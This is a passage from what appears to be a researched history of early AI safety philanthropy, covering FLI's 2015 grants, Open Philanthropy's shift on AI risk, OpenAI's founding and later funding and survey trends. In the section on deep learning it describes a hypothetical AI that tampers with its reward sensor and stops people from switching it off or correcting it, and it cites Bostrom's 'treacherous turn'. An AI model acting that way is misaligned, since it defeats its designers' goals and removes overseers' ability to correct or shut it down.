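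Christiano proposed that a machine do what a human operator would have decided if asked. This keeps a person's judgement in charge, as Karnofsky's "tool" was meant to, but the machine doesn't have to wait for an answer. Christiano noted that the machine might predict the operator wrongly, and that the operator might not understand the decision well enough to make it. He later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, though nobody has shown that this small grant contributed to it.

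Dietterich wanted AI systems to cope with what he called "unknown unknowns", things their designers had not anticipated. A standard system picks the action with the best average result according to its model of the world, which may be a terrible choice if the model leaves something out. His system would rule out actions that might be unsafe, then choose the best of those remaining. It would ask a person for help when its surroundings changed in ways it did not recognise.

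Soares announced on MIRI's blog that it had won $299,310, of which $250,000 would go to its research programme over three years. The remaining $49,310 was Grace's award. Fallenstein's team proposed to build simplified mathematical models of very capable systems, including "corrigible" ones that accept correction. They compared this to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's derivation of the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, decades before anyone launched a rocket into space. The comparison serves as a reply to Karnofsky's 2011 complaint that MIRI was trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. But Tsiolkovsky already knew the laws of motion that rockets would obey, whereas MIRI had to guess what kind of system it was describing.

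The recognition mattered more to MIRI than the money. Its research grant was worth about $83,000 a year, roughly a sixth of its spending in 2011. Karnofsky had thought MIRI lacked endorsement from people outside its own circle, and it had now passed a review by AI experts.

Grace's project, AI Impacts, studied when human-level AI might arrive and what would happen next. One part compared the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers. Another looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. If such jumps were common, a sudden jump in AI would be more plausible. Grace had found Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak, so Musk's money was paying one of the more careful critics of *Superintelligence* to test part of its argument. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this award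 and $8,700 from FHI would together pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

The Oxford-Cambridge centre received by far the largest award. The centre brought together FHI and CSER to study which AI policies governments or companies could enforce, and which would reduce risk without holding back useful technology. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the money would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of machines more intelligent than people. It noted that this growth followed the success of *Superintelligence*, which Musk had endorsed.

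FLI's published totals for the round range from $6.5 million to $7.1 million, and the awards in its list add up to $6,704,830. FLI had expected to spend about half on computer science, 35% on policy, law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. Judging by the projects' titles, the actual shares were about 60%, 33% and 7%.

About $2 million, or 30% of the total, went to groups that already worked on existential risk or belonged to effective altruism: FHI and CSER's joint centre, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. The two largest project grants went to Russell and Francesca Rossi, who both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the final meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics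 or the existing AI safety groups.

### What the grants had achieved by 2017

Open Philanthropy's April 2017 update is the fullest assessment of the programme, though its writers had ties to the programme. Dewey, who made many of the judgements, had helped FLI run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him to lead its grants on AI risk. FLI's staff also read the update before it came out. Despite these ties, its conclusions are quite modest.

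A year and a half into the projects, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy offered these numbers only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety. It then sorted most of the awards by how valuable they seemed and whether the work would have happened anyway.

| Group | Awards | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
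|---|---|---|
| Projects especially good for the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help it grow |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Worth considering for its own funding, and unlikely to have happened otherwise |
| Policy and strategy projects | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway, and it would not have funded them itself |
| People and groups within effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
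| CFAR and a summer programme it ran | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

If these groups don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 awards, and the update has no rating for the other eight. Dewey had little confidence in the ratings because nobody had studied the projects in depth. Taken at face value, they suggest that the programme's clearest contribution was the nine promising projects that would not otherwise have existed, and perhaps the four best. The eight awards within effective altruism did less to bring in new people because the recipients were already convinced.

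Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were relabelling their existing work. The request for proposals made this easy because FLI accepted near-term work, such as proving that software meets its specification. A researcher who had spent years on such proofs could truthfully describe the next one as a first step towards safe superintelligence. They would then publish much the same papers as before, and those papers would count towards the 43. Open Philanthropy did not name the researchers, to avoid harming their reputations, so it is hard to say how common the practice was.

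The low cost of the projects also surprised Open Philanthropy. Many ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. That average seems to include the Oxford-Cambridge centre. Without the centre, the other 36 awards average about $48,000 a year each over three years. A professor could use that much to pay for part of a student's work but not to build a new research group, and might well have found it easiest to put the money toward an existing project.

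Some of the benefits may have come from outside the funded projects. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy, used grant money to support a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2016. An NSF official contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include language like FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. The NSF's budget is much larger than Musk's donation, so even a slight change in what it funds could matter more than the grants. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to a US military research programme on AI systems that explain their decisions, but had no specific evidence.

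Open Philanthropy also reviewed the results of its own $1,186,000. It reported that six of the eight projects just below the original cut-off had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. In 2015 it had thought it very unlikely that FLI would have funded these projects without the extra money, but by 2017 it acknowledged that FLI might have funded some of them by shrinking other grants. Lempel believed that the results justified the money but was less sure that they justified the large amount of time he had spent.

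Open Philanthropy could not establish how far the programme had made AI safety respectable among researchers, or how much of any such change came from the grants rather than the publicity around them. It was pleased enough with FLI to give it another $100,000 in 2016, this time for general support. In explaining that grant, it said the conference had led prominent people to take AI safety more seriously when they had shown no previous interest in it.

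### From Puerto Rico to OpenAI

Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later created ChatGPT, in December 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk put in $38 million over its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He gave more than five times as much to building advanced AI as FLI's first round gave to research on making it safe.

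Both men had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* by then. Musk had also attended the January conference in Puerto Rico with Ilya Sutskever, a future leader of OpenAI who then worked at Google, and may have met him there. At the end of June, Sutskever spoke at an FLI dinner in San Francisco alongside Russell and Tallinn. A month later, Musk sat on a panel with Bostrom, Russell and Soares at an effective altruism conference. By the end of the year, Musk had recruited Sutskever to OpenAI. Given the timing, FLI may have helped connect them, but Sutskever was one of the best-known deep-learning researchers in the world, and Musk could easily have found him without FLI.

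Musk testified in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page replied that this would be fine so long as the AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than machines. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because of that insult. He said Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and he wanted a counterweight to it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that evidence filed before the trial supports the general point. It describes Musk and Altman agreeing in 2015 to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies run by Page and by Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg.

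The testimony deserves some skepticism because Musk was describing a private conversation more than a decade later, and his case depended on showing that OpenAI had betrayed an original charitable purpose. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* reports that the two sides' lawyers disputed how much AI safety had really mattered to him. But he did not invent his worry about AI for the court, since he had already cited it in 2014 when explaining why he invested in DeepMind.

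Altman has instead credited Yudkowsky, who he said had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to DT Next. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, likewise stresses the ties between Thiel, Altman and Yudkowsky, which go back well before 2014. Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010, so he helped DeepMind, which Musk came to fear, and, less directly, OpenAI, which Musk set up to oppose it.

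These accounts are compatible. *Superintelligence* had given Altman and Musk a shared description of the danger shortly before they began working together, and Altman's blog post, written at the time, is good evidence of this. The conference's role is harder to show. It brought Musk into contact with researchers who shared his concern, but the quarrel with Page, Altman's interest and Yudkowsky's influence could all have led to OpenAI without it.

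### Did OpenAI reduce the danger?

OpenAI's founders believed that a careful laboratory at the front of the field would be safer than leaving Google alone there. This is plausible if Google was careless, since it would have had no rival to restrain it. But Bostrom's discussion of competition suggests that a second laboratory reduces the time available for caution, even if the people who run it are careful. A laboratory two years ahead of everyone else can stop for a year to fix a dangerous fault and still finish first, but one only two months ahead would lose its lead.

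The journalist Karen Hao takes the critical view in *Empire of AI* (2025). She began reporting on AI in 2018 and was one of the few journalists to gain access to OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. She argues that OpenAI set off a worldwide race, according to Wink's blog post about the book, also titled *Empire of AI* (2025). Altman told people that if OpenAI did not hurry towards superintelligence, Google or China would get there first. Hao thinks nobody else could have started the race, at least not so soon.

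Her claim about timing is easier to accept than the suggestion that only OpenAI could have done it. DeepMind was already trying to build general AI when OpenAI began, and Google had ample money to fund it. The disagreement depends mostly on what Google would have done without OpenAI, which nobody can observe. OpenAI did little harm if Google would have moved just as fast anyway, but if Google would have waited longer before releasing powerful systems, OpenAI used up time that safety researchers could have had.

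The trial did not settle the matter either. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk promised to appeal (PBS).

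Altman testified that OpenAI had needed a for-profit structure to raise enough money, and he denied that it had stolen a charity, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). By then OpenAI was worth more than $850 billion. Musk acknowledged in court that his own AI company, xAI, was also for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use the reasoning behind OpenAI, and each person who acts on it adds another competitor.

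## Why did the Open Philanthropy Project change its mind about AI risk?

The Open Philanthropy Project began looking into AI risk in January 2014 and made it a major priority in the spring of 2016. GiveWell ran the project with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, so a change in its priorities could move a lot of money. Karnofsky had rejected MIRI's case in 2012, partly because he took computer scientists' silence to mean they had a good reply. He later wrote that giving up this belief did more than anything else to change his mind. He gave it up largely because of the reception of *Superintelligence* and what he heard about the Puerto Rico conference.

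For most of this period the project put AI risk behind biosecurity, which covers pandemics and biological weapons.

| Date | Biosecurity | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | First choice | Third choice, and staff disagreed about it |
| March 2015 | Top priority, with a search for a full-time specialist | In a second group, with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms |
| September 2015 | Joint top priority | Joint top priority |
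| April and May 2016 | A target of at least $10 million in grants | More senior staff time than any other cause, but no target for grants |

### The first look, January to June 2014

Karnofsky had started to doubt his theory about the experts before GiveWell began its "shallow investigation" (its term for a first, brief look at a cause) of AI risk. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked in AI. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he recalled getting the impression that their colleagues mostly had no interest in MIRI's topics, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious. These colleagues did not seem to have definite reasons for dismissing the risk. His impression was secondhand, but GiveWell's staff soon asked researchers directly.

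The Open Philanthropy Project spoke to Tom Mitchell and Stuart Russell in February 2014 and to Tom Dietterich in April, according to its 2015 write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All three later went to the Puerto Rico conference. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* records why Russell thought his field paid so little attention to long-term risks. He said the subject had long been associated with science fiction and with a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Researchers sometimes heard warnings as attacks on their field by people who feared technology, and studying distant problems would take time away from their current projects. Russell had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and concluded that most of his colleagues were not interested in the eventual effects of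 major advances.

None of this is an argument that the risk is small. Russell did mention one substantive objection, from the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009, which he remembered as mainly concluding that such technology was too far off to worry about yet. He was not neutral, since he already advised CSER and thought his colleagues were mistaken. But he knew the field from the inside, and he mostly described researchers neglecting the risk.

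His remedy was a retreat of one or two weeks, where about a dozen researchers would work out a technical framework for studying the risk. He thought government funders such as the NSF probably wouldn't pay for research until such a framework existed.

In June 2014, Alexander Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* set out which catastrophes the project might work on. He thought people now had more to fear from their own technology than from nature. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 30 periods of 10,000 years. If nature had posed a 10% risk of extinction in each period, the chance of surviving all 30 would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the natural risk is probably below 10% per period. Berger warned that this reasoning is a little suspect, because only a species that survived could do the calculation. Still, humans have no similar record of surviving technologies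 that are only decades old or don't exist yet.

Berger ranked biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) second and AI third. He was inclined to defer to most AI researchers, who did not see powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. However, he had not found a rigorous public assessment in which credible researchers explained why. He thought one might be worth funding, even if it showed the majority was right.

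Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying that he viewed the cause considerably more favorably than before. He believed the stakes were large enough to justify the work even if it had a fairly low chance of helping. The project was trying to find out whether the field's inactivity came from "justified confidence" or from neglect, and he guessed neglect. If he was right, he hoped to make AI risk a priority. *Superintelligence* went on sale the following month, so he had begun to change his mind before he saw its reception.

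### How the reaction to *Superintelligence* surprised him

Karnofsky skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, though more clearly and carefully. He later wrote that he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, including from public figures, and Russell publicly agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher relying on his own distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field also gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

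Karnofsky had thought that researchers had a strong reply to MIRI but hadn't bothered to give it. If so, *Superintelligence*, a widely read book that made the same case, should have prompted them to give it. The book got plenty of replies, but Karnofsky did not find a strong one among them. What he heard from his friends counted even more against his theory, because it suggested that researchers had never encountered the arguments and so could not have refuted them.

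Some of his other evidence was weaker than he made it sound. Praise from public figures was little evidence of what AI researchers thought. Russell's agreement was not new information, since he had explained his concerns to GiveWell in February 2014 and Berger had cited him in June. The distinction between tools and agents was also not entirely missing from the debate. Oren Etzioni had accused worried people of confusing intelligence with autonomy, which is a similar idea, and Rodney Brooks had published an article calling AI a tool and not a threat. Russell himself had told GiveWell that a program that only proved theorems would be less dangerous than one that made decisions, though it would still carry some danger, depending on who could use it and whether people acted on its results. He added that a powerful enough theorem-prover should in theory be able to check whether a design for a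 superintelligent agent was safe, which resembles Karnofsky's 2012 suggestion that people could use tools to study agents. He said experts disagreed about whether anyone could formally specify the requirements for such a design.

Karnofsky was also recalling his expectations two years after the fact. In June 2014 he had guessed that AI researchers were neglecting the problem without good reason. That is in slight tension with his recollection of strongly expecting them to pan the book, though both can be true, because people can dismiss a book for bad reasons. But by the time the reviews appeared, he was no longer the confident sceptic he had been in 2012.

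### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The project paused its investigation when it learned that FLI was planning a conference on the subject, though it still read major new material and some of the replies to it. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended the conference for the project.

In March 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* called the conference "a major update". It said the open letter made it "fairly clear" that many people with relevant expertise thought AI might bring "real risks on which meaningful preparatory research can and should be done". GiveWell now considered AI risk highly important and worth investing in.

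Karnofsky was more guarded about the letter in his 2016 account, writing that it was broad and that he had not taken it as a clear endorsement of the arguments in *Superintelligence*. This is consistent with the update, because a person can believe that AI carries real risks worth studying without accepting Bostrom's account of them. But the update made the letter sound stronger than it was, since the letter mentioned only "potential pitfalls".

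In its 2015 write-up, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it did not know how far the signatories had meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, but argued that it should be more concerned either way. If they had meant to support such research, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If not, people well placed to examine the issue had signed without engaging with it, and perhaps nobody was examining it properly.

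This doesn't work as an argument that the danger is real, because a fact cannot be evidence for the danger if its opposite would be equally good evidence. It makes more sense as an argument that the problem was neglected. If even the signatories had not looked closely at it, a donor could do some good by paying people to study it.

Lempel and Steinhardt's reports from the conference must have mattered a good deal. Karnofsky wrote that everything he knew, "including reports from the conference", had convinced him that his guess about strong hidden counterarguments was wrong. FLI's confidentiality rule makes it hard for anyone else to check what Lempel and Steinhardt heard. The best-known critics also do not appear on the attendee list, so the conference was not the best place to look for those counterarguments. The project had also looked for them by approaching senior computer scientists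 and reading the Edge.org debate, which it considered broadly representative of the case against worrying. It agreed with Russell that many critics were answering the wrong argument, such as one about conscious machines.

Even after all this, AI risk remained in the second group. GiveWell described biosecurity as the most threatening risk on its list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", but the two risks differed in how a donor could help. Governments already spent heavily on biosecurity, so a specialist might find ways to improve how they used the money. Few people worked on AI risk, and GiveWell did not think a full-time specialist would find enough to fund.

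### No field held the relevant expertise

In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that a topic as important as AI risk would have a community of recognised experts. By early 2015 he believed that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, which gave him a new explanation for the experts' silence. Judging those risks takes some knowledge of both computer science and how societies behave, and the risks had little to do with the practical problems researchers were trying to solve.

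A speech recognition researcher, for example, learns to tell whether a method will work on next year's recordings, but has no professional reason to study what a far more capable system might do to protect its goals, or whether competing companies would stop to check for such behavior. Karnofsky knew of nobody who clearly qualified as an expert on these questions, or who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

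On this view, a donor could learn very little from computer scientists' silence. Their support still mattered to Karnofsky because he was using their reactions mainly to find out whether they had a strong reply to Bostrom, rather than to confirm that Bostrom was right. They were the best people to ask for such a reply.

A more serious problem with his explanation is that people who find the argument convincing are more likely to spend years working on AI risk. If the best authorities on the subject are the people who have thought about it most, they will usually be worried about it.

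After this episode, Karnofsky wrote that he hoped to recognize the next cause "this potentially promising" faster. He would be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsements as a sign that an argument was wrong, and would need less evidence before concluding that experts had ignored an idea rather than refuted it. He would also spend more time investigating important ideas that sounded strange, but he still did not intend to bet on ideas he had not investigated.

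### Could a credible cause still be neglected?

The events that made AI risk believable also made it better known. Karnofsky worried that whatever had convinced him had also convinced other donors, so the cause might no longer be promising by the time he saw the case for it. GiveWell's March 2015 update called this the question of "crowdedness" and did not answer it.

The concern was reasonable given how small the field was. MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and FHI's budget for 2013 was about $1 million. FLI was going to spend $2 million of Musk's money a year on its first round of grants, nearly as much as those two groups combined.

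Attention to AI risk can change both a donor's estimate of the chance that the problem is real and the value of the best project that nobody else will fund. Suppose the attention leads a donor to raise that estimate from 5% to 20%, but also draws in other donors who take the best projects, so the best one left is worth half as much. A grant now looks twice as good as before (4 × ½). If the best remaining project is worth only a tenth as much, a grant looks less than half as good (4 × 1/10).

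FLI's grant competition let the project find out what still needed funding. It drew more good applications than Musk's money would cover, so the project contributed $1,186,000. In *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (September 2015), Karnofsky wrote that his staff had spent too long on this grant and should have put more effort into finding a biosecurity specialist.

The attention had also changed the field. In March, Open Philanthropy had thought too few people worked on AI risk to justify hiring a specialist, but by September the number of projects was growing so quickly that a specialist looked useful. Although Musk's gift had already funded some of the existing opportunities, the wider interest was creating new ones. Open Philanthropy hired Daniel Dewey on a trial basis to survey who was working on AI risk and who was funding them.

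In May 2016, Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same title as the 2015 write-up, that he considered the cause highly neglected, "particularly by philanthropists". Musk was now putting his time and a lot of his money into OpenAI, but the Open Philanthropy Project knew of no other private donor giving on a similar scale. Government funders were interested but seemed to face heavy constraints. Some existing groups could use substantially more money, but they had few experienced mainstream AI researchers on staff. Researchers in the mainstream field had little professional incentive to study the risks.

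Karnofsky's use of OpenAI in his argument is open to question. The laboratory said that it also wanted to reduce the danger, and Musk gave it far more than he had given FLI. Its arrival made the cause more crowded if much of its research reduced the risk, but gave a donor who cared about safety more to do if that research mostly made AI more capable. Karnofsky acknowledged that well-funded AI laboratories might end up doing essentially all the relevant work, which would make the project's efforts superfluous. He thought the case for neglectedness was fairly strong but left "plenty of room for doubt".

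### Deep learning and the other reasons

Karnofsky said several other things also changed his mind. One was learning more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system discovers by trial and error how to earn the highest reward. DeepMind had trained such a system to play Atari video games. It chose moves on the controller to get the best score, which made it an agent in the sense Karnofsky had used in 2012.

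He had known then that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might not be able to see how an AI system reached its conclusions, but he had thought both unlikely. The excitement about these methods persuaded him that his preferred kind of AI, a tool whose reasoning people could follow, was less likely to be feasible than he had thought.

In the May 2016 post he used reinforcement learning to illustrate how an accident might happen. A system playing Atari can only raise its reward by playing well. A much more capable system operating in the real world could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward so that it always reads the maximum, then stop anyone from switching the system off or changing the sensor back. This would formally solve the problem its designers had set. The system might find this solution only after learning a great deal about the world, so testers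 could easily judge an earlier version safe. The danger is much the same as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn", but the system doesn't have to pretend to be well behaved during testing.

During 2015 Karnofsky also came to think that advanced AI might arrive sooner. The project used the term "transformative AI" for AI that would bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and said he was very confident it was at least 1%.

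This was relevant to his earlier doubt about tractability. In 2011 he had compared MIRI's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. If transformative AI was a century away, current research would probably concern the wrong kind of machine, but that was less of a worry if it might arrive in 20 years. He had also come across technical problems that seemed worth working on regardless of when transformative AI arrived, such as designing systems that would not tamper with their own rewards.

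It also dealt with part of his earlier objection to betting on small probabilities. In 2010 he had complained of having no sense of MIRI's chance of success. He now had a rough estimate of the chance that the problem would become urgent soon, and it was far higher than one in a billion. The estimate was still a judgement, which he called "highly debatable", and he said he had not been able to publish everything behind it. He had no comparable estimate of how much a grant would reduce the risk.

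Karnofsky had also grown more impressed by effective altruists. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he used to put little weight on the views of some of them because they reached very unusual conclusions from simple logic without much investigation. When the project then examined many causes, several that excited effective altruists, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity, did very well by its criteria, so he began to treat their excitement as a useful sign.

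This reasoning is somewhat circular. He gave AI risk as one of his reasons for thinking better of effective altruists, and his better opinion of them as one of his reasons for taking AI risk seriously. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had influenced one another. The success of effective altruists' other causes is more independent support.

Two further reasons had little to do with AI itself. Karnofsky had learned from reading about the history of philanthropy that donors sometimes achieved remarkable things through careful reasoning, even when they could not proceed by trial and error. MIRI had also improved its operations, and its apparent lack of focus troubled him less.

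### The commitment of 2016

Karnofsky announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (2016) that AI risk would be a major priority. Dewey would now work on it full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead would give it significant time. The project hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. It set no such target for AI risk, because there were few good grants ready to make. Senior staff time was scarce, and Karnofsky expected that spending it on AI would leave less for investigating other causes.

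The May 2016 post called AI risk an "outstanding philanthropic opportunity", but its case differed from the one in *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky was concerned about accidents involving badly specified goals, but also about misuse by authoritarian governments, terrorists and others seeking power. Dario Amodei had told the project that the military uses of advanced AI might be among its most serious and least studied risks. Bostrom expected catastrophe by default. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the possible harm was so large that even an unlikely catastrophe deserved attention.

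In the months before the post, the project also asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25. About three-quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, though those who had views generally seemed supportive. The conversations are better evidence that the field had not studied the risk, as Karnofsky believed, than that the risk is real. They are also incomplete evidence, because a few prominent researchers who the project thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk.

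Karnofsky listed several ways the decision might prove wrong. The project's closest advisers and its ties to effective altruism might have created an "echo chamber". Publicity about the risk might encourage exaggerated news stories and premature regulation, which could make researchers hostile to the subject. Preventing catastrophic accidents might also be fairly easy. That September he wrote that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind, and that he still had a good deal of sympathy for people who held his former views.

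### The money since 2016

Later that year the project gave about $5.5 million to start an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, led by Russell. The grant was about 16 times the award Russell had won from FLI, and not much less than the total FLI had given to all 37 winners in its first round.

Many of the foundation's other early AI grants paid for training and new research groups. Its first grant to the programme now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, in 2019, was for $250,000. The programme was then a side project of some people connected with Stanford, and its first group had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security.

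The letter claims that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy has been called since November 2025, "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" beginning in 2015. That is a generous description of that year, when most of the new money came from Musk and the foundation added about $1.2 million. The claim is easier to defend for the years after Musk turned to OpenAI.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, gives its latest figures. Those for AI cover technical safety research, security and building the field.

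| Year | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | More than $150 million by September |

Biosecurity, the project's first choice in March 2015, received less than a fifth as much as AI in 2024 and 2025. In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed $352 million to its AI work, nearly 300 times its grant to FLI. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The foundation also moves much faster now. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In 2015 it spent months on a grant about an eighth of that size.

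Most of the recent growth has causes that came after *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference. Coefficient Giving cites AI's rapid progress, the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, and a coming wave of donations that it wants organisations to be ready for. As late as March 2026, its chief executive warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

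Alexander Berger, the chief executive, had ranked AI risk third in 2014. Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that Berger was still somewhat sceptical of the focus on AI in the foundation's early years. In his March letter, Berger wrote that he had doubted whether the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow, but it continued each year. He had come to see that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

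## Did other effective altruists give AI risk a higher priority?

Other effective altruists also came to rank AI risk higher, but most did so more slowly than the Open Philanthropy Project. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put it at the top of its list of problems in 2016, the same year Open Philanthropy made it a major priority. In a 2017 survey of the movement, about 16% of respondents called AI the top priority, while 41% chose global poverty. The two causes only drew level in the 2024 survey.

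### What the surveys asked

Volunteers first surveyed effective altruists in May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence* went on sale, and asked which of ten causes they supported. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, counted 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists. Of these, 579 supported work on poverty and 332 supported work on AI risk, which came fifth, just ahead of environmentalism and animals. MIRI had 77 donors among the respondents, more than any organisation except GiveWell's three recommended charities. AI risk already had a sizeable following before Bostrom's book came out.

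AI risk may have had fewer supporters among effective altruists than the survey suggested. The survey team advertised on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. About 31% of the respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. Hurford and colleagues warned that they had quite possibly reached too many LessWrong users, who were more likely than others to support work on existential risk.

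From November 2015, the survey team asked people to rate each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. Someone who thought AI deserved a little money and poverty a great deal could have said in 2014 that they supported both, but would have rated them very differently on the new scale, so the 2014 answers can't serve as a baseline. The first ratings were collected 16 months after *Superintelligence* was published and ten months after the Puerto Rico conference, so no survey of effective altruists used the same question before and after these events.

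| Survey | Answer counted | AI risk | Poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Supports the cause | 41% | 71% |
| November 2015 | Calls it the top priority | At most 9.4% | 37% |
| 2017 | Calls it the top priority | 16% | 41% |

The 2015 figure for AI is only an upper limit. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Cundy, 2016) reported that the second most popular top priority was "prioritisation", meaning research into which causes are best, with 9.4%, so AI must have had no more than that.

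AI's share appeared to rise by 2017, but so did the shares for poverty and prioritisation. The analysts may have calculated their percentages differently in the two years, for example by leaving out people who skipped the question. Comparing AI with poverty within each survey avoids this problem. In 2015, at most 25 people put AI first for every 100 who put poverty first. In 2017, the figure was 39 (237 people against 601). The share of respondents who thought effective altruists should devote no resources to AI also fell, from about 16% in 2015 to about 6% in 2017.

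The movement's membership was changing quickly. The 2015 survey reached 2,352 effective altruists, nearly three times as many as the year before. A commenter on .impact's announcement of the results pointed out that 37% of them had first got involved in 2015 and another 24% in 2014, so many could not have answered the first survey. LessWrong had introduced only 20% of the 2015 respondents to effective altruism, down from 31%. Since LessWrong users gave AI risk a higher priority than other effective altruists did, this shift would have lowered the average priority even if nobody had changed their mind.

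### The people who answered twice

To account for changing membership, Hurford and Barnett (2017) compared the ratings of 184 people who had answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Thirty-six of them (19.57%) raised AI to a top or near-top cause and seven (3.8%) dropped it from that group, a net gain of 29 people, the largest for any cause. Far-future work other than AI gained 14, poverty lost eight, and politics lost 13.

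A simple test shows whether the gain for AI could be chance. Suppose that people who changed their minds were equally likely to move in either direction. The 43 changes are then like 43 tosses of a coin, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 36 to 7 is

2 × [C(43,0) + C(43,1) + … + C(43,7)] / 2⁴³ ≈ 0.000009,

where C(43,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 43. This is about 1 in 110,000. The same test gives quite different answers for the other changes.

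| Change between 2015 and 2017 | Raised | Lowered | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a top or near-top cause | 36 | 7 | 1 in 110,000 |
| AI as the top cause | 24 | 13 | 1 in 10 |
| Poverty as a top or near-top cause | 9 | 17 | 1 in 6 |
| Poverty as the top cause | 11 | 35 | 1 in 1,900 |

AI risk clearly gained respectability in this group, but the evidence that more people ranked it first is weak. Many people stopped ranking poverty first, but most of them still rated it highly.

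The group included fewer than one in twelve of the 2015 respondents. Hurford and Barnett matched people by a scrambled version of their email address, which protected anonymity but missed anyone who had changed address or hadn't given one. The group was also unusual, because people who fill in a long survey twice in two years are probably more committed than most.

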